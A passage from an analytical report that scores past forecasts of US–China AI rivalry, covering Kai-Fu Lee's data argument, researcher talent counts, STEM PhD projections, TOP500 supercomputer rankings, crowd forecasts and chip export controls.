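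He was wrong about models at first but right later. At the end of 2023, the best French model scored slightly higher than the best Chinese one, but by September 2026 France was almost 15 points behind, while China was only about five points behind the United States. He was still wrong about the size of the industry in early 2025. The estimate cited by The Wire China put China's AI sector at about the same size as Britain's, so the large gap was between the United States and every other country, including China.

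Lee's related forecast about markets has been fairly accurate. He expected American companies to dominate in developed countries and Chinese companies to have a better chance in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Chan reported in 2026 that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were selling more AI services abroad, particularly in emerging markets. But Chinese models had also spread in developed countries. Developers in Japan were building on them, and Airbnb's chief executive said that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

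### Why user data did not help with language models

Lee's data argument described the AI of 2018 reasonably well. Most commercial systems then learned from labelled examples, such as a photograph with a name attached or a loan with a record of whether the borrower repaid it. Labels are expensive when people have to write them, but Lee pointed out that internet users provide them for free, because every click or purchase gives the company a record of what someone wanted. A company with more users therefore gets more labels, makes a better product and attracts more users.

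With language models, companies no longer depended on users to label most of their training data. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and the text itself contains the right answer, so an ordinary page supplies hundreds of labelled examples. Companies could gather most of the text they needed from public websites, books and computer code. American companies had as much access to that material as Chinese ones, and much of it was in English.

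The data China had the most of were also the wrong kind for training general-purpose models. Food orders help a delivery company plan its routes, but they contain almost nothing about how to write a contract, find a bug in a program or prove a theorem. WeChat holds an enormous amount of text, but private chats are mostly short and repetitive, and a model trained on them might reveal people's secrets. Even the sameness that Lee valued became a weakness, because these models benefit from text on as many subjects and in as many styles as possible.

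Text was widely available, so methods and compute were the main constraints on companies. Chan, for example, told Congress that a shortage of compute was holding back Chinese AI companies, and didn't mention a shortage of data. Later methods further reduced the value of user data. Reasoning models learn partly by attempting problems that a program can check, so a company with enough compute can produce much of its own training material.

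The strongest evidence against the data argument comes from Lee's own company. He founded 01.AI in March 2023, and eight months later it released Yi-34B, which was the best Chinese model on Epoch's index at the end of that year. A start-up with no messaging app, payment system or delivery service had outscored Alibaba, which held the shopping records of hundreds of millions of people. DeepSeek and Moonshot later did the same. If user data had been decisive, it would have been very hard for any of the three to overtake Alibaba. (The food delivery company Meituan has also built a popular model, but there is no sign that its delivery records helped.)

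Lee still defended the argument in 2023. Evdaimon (2023) quotes him in *AI Superpowers*, a conversation with a former colleague: "I certainly stand by the point that data is the new oil." Lee conceded that new privacy rules and stricter regulators had ended the Chinese internet giants' freedom. He also conceded that American chip controls were a setback, but thought companies could mostly get round them by using larger numbers of weaker chips.

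Lee's forecast depended on China having a kind of data that the United States lacked. The comparison with oil is defensible if "data" includes public text, which every language model needs, but then the comparison gives no reason to expect China to lead.

His other mistake was to bet against an early breakthrough, even though he had allowed for one in the book. In early 2020 he told Project Syndicate that human-level AI was "many decades away". The advances he said it would need included understanding natural language and learning from a few examples. A few months later, OpenAI published GPT-3 in a paper whose main finding was that a large language model could pick up new tasks from a handful of examples. GPT-3 was far from human-level, so it didn't refute his timetable, but it showed that the age of discovery wasn't over, contrary to what the rest of his argument assumed.

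By early 2025, other experts considered the forecast a failure. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told The Wire China that the prediction of Chinese leadership "certainly seems to have been premature". The article also called China's progress in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) "notably underwhelming". DeepSeek's release of R1 that same month undermined that judgment. Sundararajan's narrower comment has proved more accurate because American models stayed ahead.

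### Surveillance, robots and driverless cars

The data argument works better when the data match the task, most clearly in facial recognition. The state gave favoured Chinese companies identity photographs that were already labelled with names. Street cameras supplied pictures of the same people in poor light and at odd angles. American companies had no comparable source. Lee told the 2025 conference that China had used computer vision, speech recognition and translation "more widely". He was judging his own forecast, but the earlier contest results are consistent with his assessment.

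China's adoption of robots also fits Lee's forecast of rapid deployment. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published by the International Federation of Robotics in September 2026, reports that China's share of new industrial robots rose from 54% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. However, China has fewer robots per worker than any other country in the table, according to figures from an earlier federation release.

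| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 166 |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,220 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | 449 |

China installed more than nine times as many robots as the United States, yet it had about half as many per worker. The federation's figures imply that China had roughly 120 million manufacturing workers for its two million robots. South Korea, with a far smaller population, had more than seven times as many robots per worker as China. The total better measures a country's weight in the industry, while the figure per worker shows how automated a typical factory is. A forecast that China would "lead in robots" is therefore right or wrong depending on which measure the scorer chose beforehand.

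These figures are also a doubtful measure of AI because many factory robots repeat one fixed movement and learn nothing. Humanoid robots would be a better test, and China makes large numbers of those too. Chan reported that the Chinese company Unitree had built more than 5,000 in 2025, although he thought American companies such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind had the best models for controlling robots.

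User data explain little of the Chinese success, which Lee himself credited to low costs, a better supply chain and fast turnaround. Data may matter more in the next stage, because companies cannot download a large store of robot movements from the internet. According to Chan, local governments in China have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to record training data. If this effort succeeds, it will support the idea that data can decide a contest, but not Lee's claim about mobile phones and payments.

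Lee was right about how driverless cars would improve but wrong about which country would lead. Cars on the road meet rare situations that engineers would never think of, so a company that drives more learns more. Lee predicted that if the United States slowed driverless trucks to protect drivers' jobs, Chinese companies would collect the data, improve the technology and export it. American regulators let driverless taxis expand quickly, though the outcome for trucks may still be different.

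Waymo, a sister company of Google, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet in each city add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Official figures show that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A little under 60% of its cars were in the state. If the rest were equally busy, Waymo would have given about 2.6 million rides nationwide that month, well short of the four million in Herger's headline.

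Those numbers show that driverless taxis had become an ordinary service in parts of the United States, though Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The numbers aren't enough to show which country was ahead in use, because Baidu, WeRide and others run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. A fair comparison would need the number of paid rides without a safety driver in each country, counted the same way for the same month.

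### Who uses language models

Use of language models is harder to compare between countries because the usual measures favour different business models. Revenue favours American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, while downloads favour Chinese companies, which mostly give their models away.

By April 2026, Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Chan's testimony to Congress. Developers had also built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones, and Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular family. In 2025, Lee said that the ten highest-rated open models were all Chinese.

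Downloads are a poor measure of total use. People use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without downloading a model, so the count leaves out the most popular American products. A hobbyist who downloads a model and never opens it may also count the same as a company that serves a million customers from one copy. China leads in open-weight models in 2026, but the claim that the world mostly uses Chinese AI would need other evidence.

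Developers chose Chinese open models because they were free, good and easy to adapt. The amount of user data in China, which Lee emphasized in 2018, wasn't a factor in that choice. His point about speed and hard competition holds up better, since rival Chinese companies released strong models in quick succession and kept prices low.

Lee told the 2025 conference that American companies would "clearly" lead in adopting AI, because Chinese firms had not developed the habit of paying for software by subscription. That is a good reason to expect American firms to spend more on AI, but a weaker reason to expect more of them to use it, since a Chinese factory can run a free copy of Qwen. A scorer should therefore decide in advance whether "adoption" means the share of firms that use AI or the amount they spend on it, and should use one survey with the same questions in both countries. For individuals,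 the scorer should choose between the number of users and the share of people who use AI, because a large country can have the most users while a small one has the highest share, just as South Korea leads in robots per worker.

### PwC's estimate for 2030

The best-known economic forecast of the period came from the consultancy PwC in June 2017, and Lee cited it in his essay. In a news release, PwC estimated that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it 14% larger than it would otherwise be. AI would raise output by 26% in China and 14.5% in North America. According to China Daily's *China to reap rewards of AI economic boost* (2017), the two together would gain $10.7 trillion, almost 70% of the total.

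The verdict on PwC's forecast is "not yet due" until national statistics for 2030 come out in 2031. Those statistics alone won't be enough to score it, because PwC compared an economy with AI to the same economy without it, and nobody will ever observe the second one. China's output in 2030 could be far above its 2017 level even if AI contributed very little, or lower than people expected in 2017 even if AI contributed a lot.

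PwC's forecast covers 2016 to 2030. Over those 14 years, a 14% gain for the world would require about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year, and a 26% gain for China would require about 1.7 points. If AI added almost nothing to growth before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the whole gain has to come in eight years, which would require about 1.7 points a year for the world and 2.9 for China. Effects of that size should be visible in productivity figures, so their absence would be strong evidence against the forecast.

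Productivity gains would be weaker evidence for PwC's forecast than their absence would be against it, because productivity also rises for other reasons. A scorer could choose a method now, such as estimating AI's contribution to output per hour in each industry, and apply it to both countries. The estimate should leave out spending on building data centres, which raises GDP while it lasts, because PwC expected the gains to come from higher productivity and from consumers buying better products.

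The comparison between countries may be easier to score than the dollar amounts. PwC expected China to gain almost twice as much as North America relative to the size of its economy. An error that changed both estimates by the same proportion would not affect that ratio, so a scorer could judge it even if the $15.7 trillion total were still disputed.

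## Forecasts based on talent

Kai-Fu Lee expected top researchers to matter less once companies had learned how to use deep learning. Other forecasters thought top researchers would decide which country led. In 2019 and 2020, the United States was far ahead in most counts of these researchers. But many of its top researchers had grown up in China, so the forecasts depended on whether researchers from China would keep moving to the United States and stay.

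### Ways to count researchers

The best-known counts of AI talent came from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that has since closed. MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions, and treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. For a sample of them, it recorded where each person had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. It published the results for the 2019 conference in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) and for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* applied the same method to almost 4,000 authors from 2025.

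| NeurIPS | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Works for a Chinese institution | Works for a US institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the workplace shares for 2022. The American figure of 18% comes from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

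In the 2022 data, which country leads depends on how researchers are assigned to countries. China led by 29 points when researchers were counted by the country of their first degree, and the United States led by 14 points when they were counted by the country of their employer. Someone who studied at Tsinghua University and then joined Google counts for China by first degree and for the United States by employer. Counting by employer better indicates who will build next year's models, but counting by first degree is more useful for a longer forecast because it shows where future employees could come from.

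The comparison also depends on the level of researcher counted. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) found that people born in China made up about a quarter of the authors at the 2018 conference, but only 10 of the 113 whose papers earned an oral presentation. All ten worked in the United States or were about to. By 2022, China had nearly caught up as a source of top researchers. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that 26% of the top 2% had first degrees from China and 28% from the United States, though far more of them still worked in the United States than in China.

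Multinational companies are hard to assign to one country. MacroPolo's 2019 analysis used the location of their headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution.

Counting only first authors would have changed little in 2025. The Economist also listed papers by country, and MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) notes that it classified them by where the first author worked. China had 2,152 papers and the United States 1,810, or about 37% and 31% of the total. South Korea came third with 244. This list supports the 37% and 32% in the table, which came from a sample of 600 papers. Co-authors often work in the same country, so a five-point gap in that sample could have been due to chance.

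Broader counts of AI talent disagree much more. Stanford HAI counted 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States and wrote that no country had more AI talent, but its data left out China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported that China had about 30,000 AI researchers. The data firm behind that figure considered it more than the total for America, Britain and Europe, so by its definition the United States had fewer than 30,000.

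Percentages can also mislead when their base is unclear. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reported that mainland China contributed about 44% to another conference, ICLR, and Hong Kong 7.7%. These percentages covered only the 50 institutions that contributed most, but some social media users concluded that China had produced over half of all the papers.

### What forecasters knew in 2019 and 2020

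The American lead relied heavily on immigrants. About two-thirds of the top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree abroad, most often in China. Once they had come to the United States for graduate school, they rarely left. MacroPolo found that 88% of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school there stayed to work, and 10% went back to China. (Its estimate from a year earlier was 78%, but that came from only 14 people.)

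CSET's *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and others, provided stronger evidence. It traced the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from American universities. More than 80% of the foreign graduates stayed for at least five years, as did more than 90% of the Chinese graduates. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. A year later, Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham studied graduates' plans and found little evidence that the United States was becoming less attractive, even to Chinese students.

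Some writers took these figures as a sign of Chinese weakness. A Foreign Policy article quoted by CSET said that China was sending the United States its "brightest AI scientists" and that most were not going home. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* identified the problem as brain drain. Both articles were right about the people who had left, but forecasters also needed to know how many students would go abroad in the future, which stay rates don't measure. MacroPolo had warned in 2019 that such data might be a "lagging indicator".

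### The forecasts and their scores

Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo made the clearest case that immigration would keep the United States ahead. In MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019), Ma argued that the country could maintain its edge by importing talent, the one ingredient of AI in which it "definitively" led China. (That was too pessimistic about hardware, where Jeffrey Ding had given the United States eight times China's share.)

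Zwetsloot made the opposite forecast from similar evidence. Without serious changes to immigration policy, he wrote, the United States "stands to lose a vital asset" in the competition for AI leadership. The 2020 MacroPolo analysis concluded that the American lead "could be disrupted" by policies that stopped or reversed the flow of researchers.

None of these three forecasts has a deadline, so they are too vague to score under the rules used for other forecasters. The last column shows how they would score with a deadline of the end of 2025.

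| Forecast | Condition | Verdict | With a 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, April 2019: the US keeps its edge by importing talent | America "remains open" | Too vague to score | Wrong on researchers, right on models |
| Zwetsloot, December 2019: the US loses a vital asset | No serious immigration reform | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| MacroPolo, June 2020: the US lead could be disrupted | Policy stops or reverses the flow | Too vague to score | Excluded, because the condition wasn't met |
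| CSET, August 2021: China awards nearly twice as many STEM PhDs as the US in 2025 | Current enrolment patterns | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Ma's result depends on whether America remained open, which is debatable. According to NCSES, Chinese citizens on temporary visas earned 23,345 American doctorates in science and engineering from 2020 to 2023, more than in the previous four years. But many had enrolled before visa restrictions tightened in 2018. A scorer who thinks the restrictions ended that openness would exclude the forecast.

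Zwetsloot's result depends on what the "asset" was. If it was the largest share of the world's top researchers, the United States had lost it by December 2025, but if it was the ability to keep foreign graduates, the country still had most of it. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) quoted another warning from the same study, that even a brief rise in other countries' appeal could have "potentially irreversible consequences". That warning is even harder to test.

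MacroPolo's analysts also calculated that the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers if every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave for China. Applied to the 2019 shares, that loss would leave the United States with 42% and China with 28%. The second tracker showed the same shares in 2022, although there had been no expulsion. The forecasters were right that the lead was fragile, but it shrank in a different way from the one they feared.

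### The forecast of PhD numbers

The most precise talent forecast came from Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*. They projected that in 2025 China would award 77,179 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including medicine, and the United States 39,959.

The forecasters estimated how many STEM doctorates China would award in 2025 from the 83,134 students it admitted to STEM doctoral programmes in 2019. For every 100 students who began such a programme in China, about 93 earned a doctorate six years later. The United States didn't publish the same data, so the forecasters assumed that the number of American graduates would grow by 2.85% a year, as new enrolments had.

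The projection has done well so far. It projected 55,396 Chinese doctorates and 36,728 American ones for 2022. ITIF's *America’s Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) put the actual numbers at 50,970 and 33,820. Assuming that ITIF counted the same fields, both projections were about 9% too high, so the projected ratio of Chinese to American doctorates, 1.51, was almost exactly right.

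Other definitions give very different ratios for the same year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which includes the social sciences, found that China awarded 19% more doctorates than the United States. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (White House, January 2025), which excludes medicine and agriculture, put the difference at 99%. The forecast for 2025 should therefore be scored with CSET's own definition, but that isn't possible yet because the Chinese data in NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by selected country* (2026) stop at 2022.

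The forecast will deserve only modest credit even if it comes true. China had led in STEM doctorates since 2007, so the persistence baseline also predicted a Chinese lead, and the students who would graduate by 2025 had already enrolled. A lead in STEM doctorates is also weak evidence of a lead in AI. The White House economists found that American universities still trained 90% more of the top AI researchers with PhDs than Chinese universities did.

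### How the American lead disappeared

The trackers can show which researchers account for the fall in the American share. The table divides that share by where researchers took their first degree. Its figures are calculated from published percentages, including one for 2022 in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and rounding affects the totals.

| Top researchers at US institutions, as a share of the world total | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
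|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| First degree in the United States | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| First degree elsewhere or unknown | 25% | 11% | 10% |
| Total | 59% | 42% | 32% |

Researchers educated in neither country accounted for most of the fall between 2019 and 2022. The share educated in China held steady at 16%, so visa restrictions on Chinese researchers can't have been the main cause in those years. Other countries were keeping more of their own graduates. In 2019, nearly all top researchers from India worked abroad, but by 2022 a fifth had stayed in India.

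The American share could have fallen without any researchers leaving. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, American institutions had more than twice as many top-tier researchers in 2025 as in 2019, and Chinese institutions had about 13 times as many.

China gained because its universities educated a larger share of the world's top researchers and more of those graduates stayed. About a third of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The two changes contributed about equally, since each roughly doubled China's share.

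By contrast, the exodus of Chinese researchers that many had feared was small. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. NCSES found that 83% of Chinese citizens were still in the United States about five years after earning an American doctorate in science or engineering, and 85% after about ten.

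America's attraction may be weakening. In the NCSES survey, the share of new Chinese PhD graduates who planned to stay fell from 82.7% in 2012–15 to 78.7% in 2020–23. The Economist reported that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, describes a steady fall in American retention since 2009. But the last two sources relied on published papers, so they may miss people who join secretive American companies and stop publishing, while still counting those who return to Chinese universities. The NCSES survey avoids this problem, though its results stop in 2023.

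The effect of visa policy is uncertain. Students had more reasons to avoid the United States after 2018, including visa delays and being suspected of spying, but they also had better universities and employers at home. Much of the shift had happened by 2022, and some of that year's authors must have chosen a graduate school before the restrictions began. Visa limits probably sped up a change already under way.

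### The 89% fall in arrivals

Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. The underlying data peaked at 324.6 in 2022, above the 2017 figure of about 236 implied by the 89% drop, and then fell to 26.0 in 2025.

The measure is also a net flow (arrivals minus departures), so it can fall because more people leave, even if just as many arrive. A positive figure means that the United States was still gaining researchers. The figures appear to be monthly averages. If so, the country gained about 300 people in 2025 and about 3,900 in the peak year, and even the peak gain was less than 2% of its current total. The fall is a bad sign for the future supply of researchers, but it is too recent and too small to have affected which country had the best models in 2026. The data cover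 talent outside China, so they are also a poor guide to movement between the United States and China.

### Whether talent predicted capability

Counts by employer matched the ranking of AI models until 2025, when China led the counts but the best public model was still American. China led the counts by first degree throughout, so predictions of the leader based on them would have been wrong each time. Neither count improved on the persistence baseline, which was right each time.

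Talent data predicted China's rise much better. In 2019 Chinese institutions employed 10.6% of the top researchers and European ones 10.2%, so a forecaster who looked only at where researchers worked would have had no reason to expect China to pull ahead of Europe. But 29% of the top researchers had earned their first degrees in China and 17% in Europe, and a forecaster who looked at those figures would have correctly expected China to become the main challenger. By September 2026 the best Chinese model was close behind the best American one, while the best French model was far behind both.

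Supporters of the talent argument can reply that training people takes time to affect models. Yang Zhilin finished a first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, took a PhD in the United States and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in 2026, 11 years after that first degree. Many of the people behind China's recent growth are much younger. According to The Economist, 47% of active AI researchers in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

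The delay can be shorter, though. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 had a foreign degree, which suggests that a company can make good use of young local graduates. (Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* makes this claim about the whole team, but the Hoover Institution found that some authors of DeepSeek's papers had studied or worked in the United States.) The reply can be checked only if its supporters say how long the delay should be. With a delay of five years, for example, China should have the best public model by the end of 2030.

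Counting people also gives each of them the same weight. Yang was one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 who went to work for Chinese institutions, and his departure led to the company with the best Chinese model of 2026. A forecast based on the stay rate alone would have missed this, since only ten departures out of 100 would suggest that America had succeeded in retaining talent.

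Counts of conference authors may also be a poor measure of AI talent. Chinese academics often need NeurIPS papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. The Economist therefore looked at 483 people who had contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. Such lists are more useful to forecasters because they show who builds the leading models, but companies seldom release them.

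The Economist forecasts that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. This forecast came too late to count among those from 2015 to 2022. If the shares of top researchers working in each country kept changing as they did between 2022 and 2025, China would have 46% and the United States 22% by 2028, close to that ratio. But at the same rate, the American share would reach zero by about 2035, so the trend has to slow at some point.

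## Forecasts based on computing power and chips

Training AI models takes computing power, so some forecasters compared countries by how much each had. A count of supercomputers in late 2017 suggested that China was already ahead, but the market for AI chips suggested that China depended on the United States and its allies.

### Counting supercomputers

The usual source for the count is the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published every June and November. In June 2017 the United States had 169 of them and China 160. Feldman (2017) reported in *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* that by November China had 202 and the United States 143, the lowest American figure since the list began. China had also passed the United States in combined speed for the first time, with 35.4% of the total against 29.6%, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China leads supercomputer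 pack in latest Top500 ranking*.

In January 2020, Eric Schmidt told the House science committee that the United States still led in AI, but he cited a projection that China would overtake it in five to ten years if current trends continued. "I think that's about right," he said (Schmidt, 2020, *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*). His first supporting fact was that China had "almost twice as many supercomputers". The ratio in late 2017 was only 1.4 to 1, so he must have used a newer list, probably the one he and Graham Allison cited in August 2020, which had 219 Chinese and 116 American machines.

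Schmidt's forecast is not yet due, because his ten years end in January 2030. The lower end of his range passed in January 2025, when American models were still ahead. The forecast also adds little independent evidence, because Schmidt had already made several similar ones and he also supported this one with the Allen Institute's projection about the top 1% of AI papers.

Counting how many of the 500 fastest supercomputers each country has is a poor way to compare even their supercomputing power, because the 500th fastest counts as much as the fastest. The United States was ahead in combined speed two months before Schmidt testified.

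### What the list leaves out

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. Solving *n* equations with *n* unknowns takes about 2*n*³/3 arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the machine's speed. A machine running at one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second, would solve a million equations in under a second.

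Linpack requires each number to be accurate to about 16 digits. Scientists need such precision when they simulate nuclear weapons or the weather, because small errors build up over many steps. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and AI chips get much of their speed from using them. A computer can therefore score very well on Linpack but be mediocre at training AI models.

The list also leaves out most of the computers that matter for AI. Its organisers rank only systems they know about, and most cloud companies don't enter theirs. Running the test would take a large machine away from paying work, and a high rank would probably bring these companies few customers. Microsoft is a partial exception, with one system in seventh place in June 2026.

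Critics made this objection as soon as China took the lead. The Next Platform, a website about high-end computing, called it "utterly ridiculous" to suggest that the United States had less computing power than China. It estimated that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon could together reach 2,500 exaflops or more on Linpack. That figure must be far too high, since it is over a thousand times the speed of the fastest machine on the 2026 list. But even a thousandth of it would have been 27 times the speed of the top-ranked Chinese machine at the time.

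China then stopped submitting machines to the list, which made comparison harder. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates this to 2023, after years of American restrictions on chips and computing. The most powerful Chinese machines may have been missing for longer. In 2021 China was developing three exascale systems (capable of at least one exaflop), and none had appeared on the list by the end of 2025.

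China returned to first place on the Linpack test in June 2026 with LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen built with Chinese-designed processors. LineShine came fourth on a second test, which resembles AI work more closely because it does most of its arithmetic at lower precision. The table gives the speeds in exaflops from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | Country | Linpack | Test closer to AI work |
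|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 |

LineShine was 22% faster than El Capitan on Linpack but less than half as fast on the other test. It has no AI chips, likely because of American controls on chipmaking tools, Reuters reported. Even the second test overstates China's position because, like Linpack, it omits most of the cloud companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if those companies entered.

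A 2020 forecast that China would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2026 would have been right by the official ranking, but it would have been a bad guide to which country had the most computing power for AI.

### Crowd forecasts about supercomputers

Forecasting sites based questions on the TOP500 list because it provided clear answers on known dates. The table shows three of these questions about the United States' position on the list.

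| Question | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Persistence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the United States still have the largest share of combined speed in November 2019? | 81% | Yes | Right |
| Will the United States have the fastest machine in June 2022? | 58% | Yes | Wrong |
| What share of combined speed will the United States have in November 2022? | 38.6% (median) | 43.7% | Too low |

The first question comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States continue to be the country with the largest* (2019). Its 72 forecasters had a Brier score of 0.036, which is good but worse than the persistence baseline's 0.

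On the second question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022?* (2021), the crowd did beat persistence. Japan's Fugaku held first place when the question opened, so a forecast of no change would have scored 1. The crowd's 58% scored 0.176, only a little better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. It was also the last forecast before the result, made after forecasters had followed the progress of the new American machines for ten months.

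The third question also came from Metaculus, where 32 forecasters made their estimates almost two years ahead. Their forecast was five points too low, but the middle half of their probability distribution, from 31.6% to 45.7%, included the outcome. The American share was still only 30.6% in June 2021, so a forecast of no change would have been about 13 points too low.

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, determined the answers to both of the 2022 questions. In November 2022 it ran at 1.10 exaflops, out of a total of 4.86 for the whole list. Without it, the American share would have been about 27%. Forecasters were mostly estimating whether the laboratory would finish Frontier on time and whether China would submit a faster machine if it had one, neither of which depends much on a country's strength in AI.

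### Who could make AI chips

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes many of the best ones. TSMC needs equipment from a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms. China can't easily replace any of these suppliers.

Tim Hwang, a researcher affiliated with the MIT Media Lab, argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that governments would struggle to control AI research, software or specialists, because researchers publish openly and anyone can download the tools. But chips come from a few companies with enormous fixed factories, so he expected rivalry over AI to become largely a rivalry over the supply of chips.

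He also thought that computing power could partly replace data, for example when a program learns by playing against itself. That view has held up better than Kai-Fu Lee's argument, made six months later, that data would decide which country would lead.

Hwang did not forecast which country would lead. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the United States could deny China advanced chips, or whether China could make its own.

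Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, made the argument familiar in Washington. In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), he divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power. In a Foreign Affairs article that summer, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he conceded that China did well in data and algorithms, but he thought policymakers were neglecting computing power, which he called "a powerful point of leverage between nations". This isn't a forecast of leadership either, because a country may not use its leverage.

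Buchanan had a technical reason for his emphasis. Earlier in 2020, OpenAI researchers had published "scaling laws" showing that language models improved predictably when trained with more computing power, and GPT-3 soon provided a practical example. If the pattern continued, the country with the most AI chips could expect to build the best models.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, came closer to a checkable claim. They reported that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold over 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2%. They wrote that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced chip factories if those three countries stopped selling it this equipment. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would then fall from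 3% to 0.2%.

Khan and Flynn also expected that the Dutch ban on selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment to China would keep Chinese factories from getting beyond "7 nanometres" for the foreseeable future. This equipment prints the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang, March 2018 | Rivalry over AI becomes largely a rivalry over chip supply | None | Right |
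| Schmidt, January 2020 | China overtakes the United States in AI in five to ten years | Current trends | Not yet due |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | China can hardly develop or maintain advanced chip factories | Three countries deny it equipment | Excluded, because the condition was only partly met |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Chinese factories don't get beyond 7 nanometres | The EUV ban continues | Too vague to score |

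Hwang's claim has no deadline, but the export controls of October 2022 are enough to count it as right. The condition for Khan and Flynn's claim about factories was only partly met because China could still buy a lot of equipment. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, said that sales of that equipment to China had doubled after the controls.

The EUV ban did continue, but "the foreseeable future" sets no deadline. The 7-nanometre threshold is also inexact. Khan and Flynn treated it as the size of a transistor, but chipmakers were already using such numbers as product names that no longer matched any one measurement. Transistors per square millimetre would be a better measure for scoring.

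### Controls that followed from the argument

The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei and helped keep EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), the government tightened the chip rules in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 it also capped sales to most other countries, but the Trump administration later withdrew the caps.

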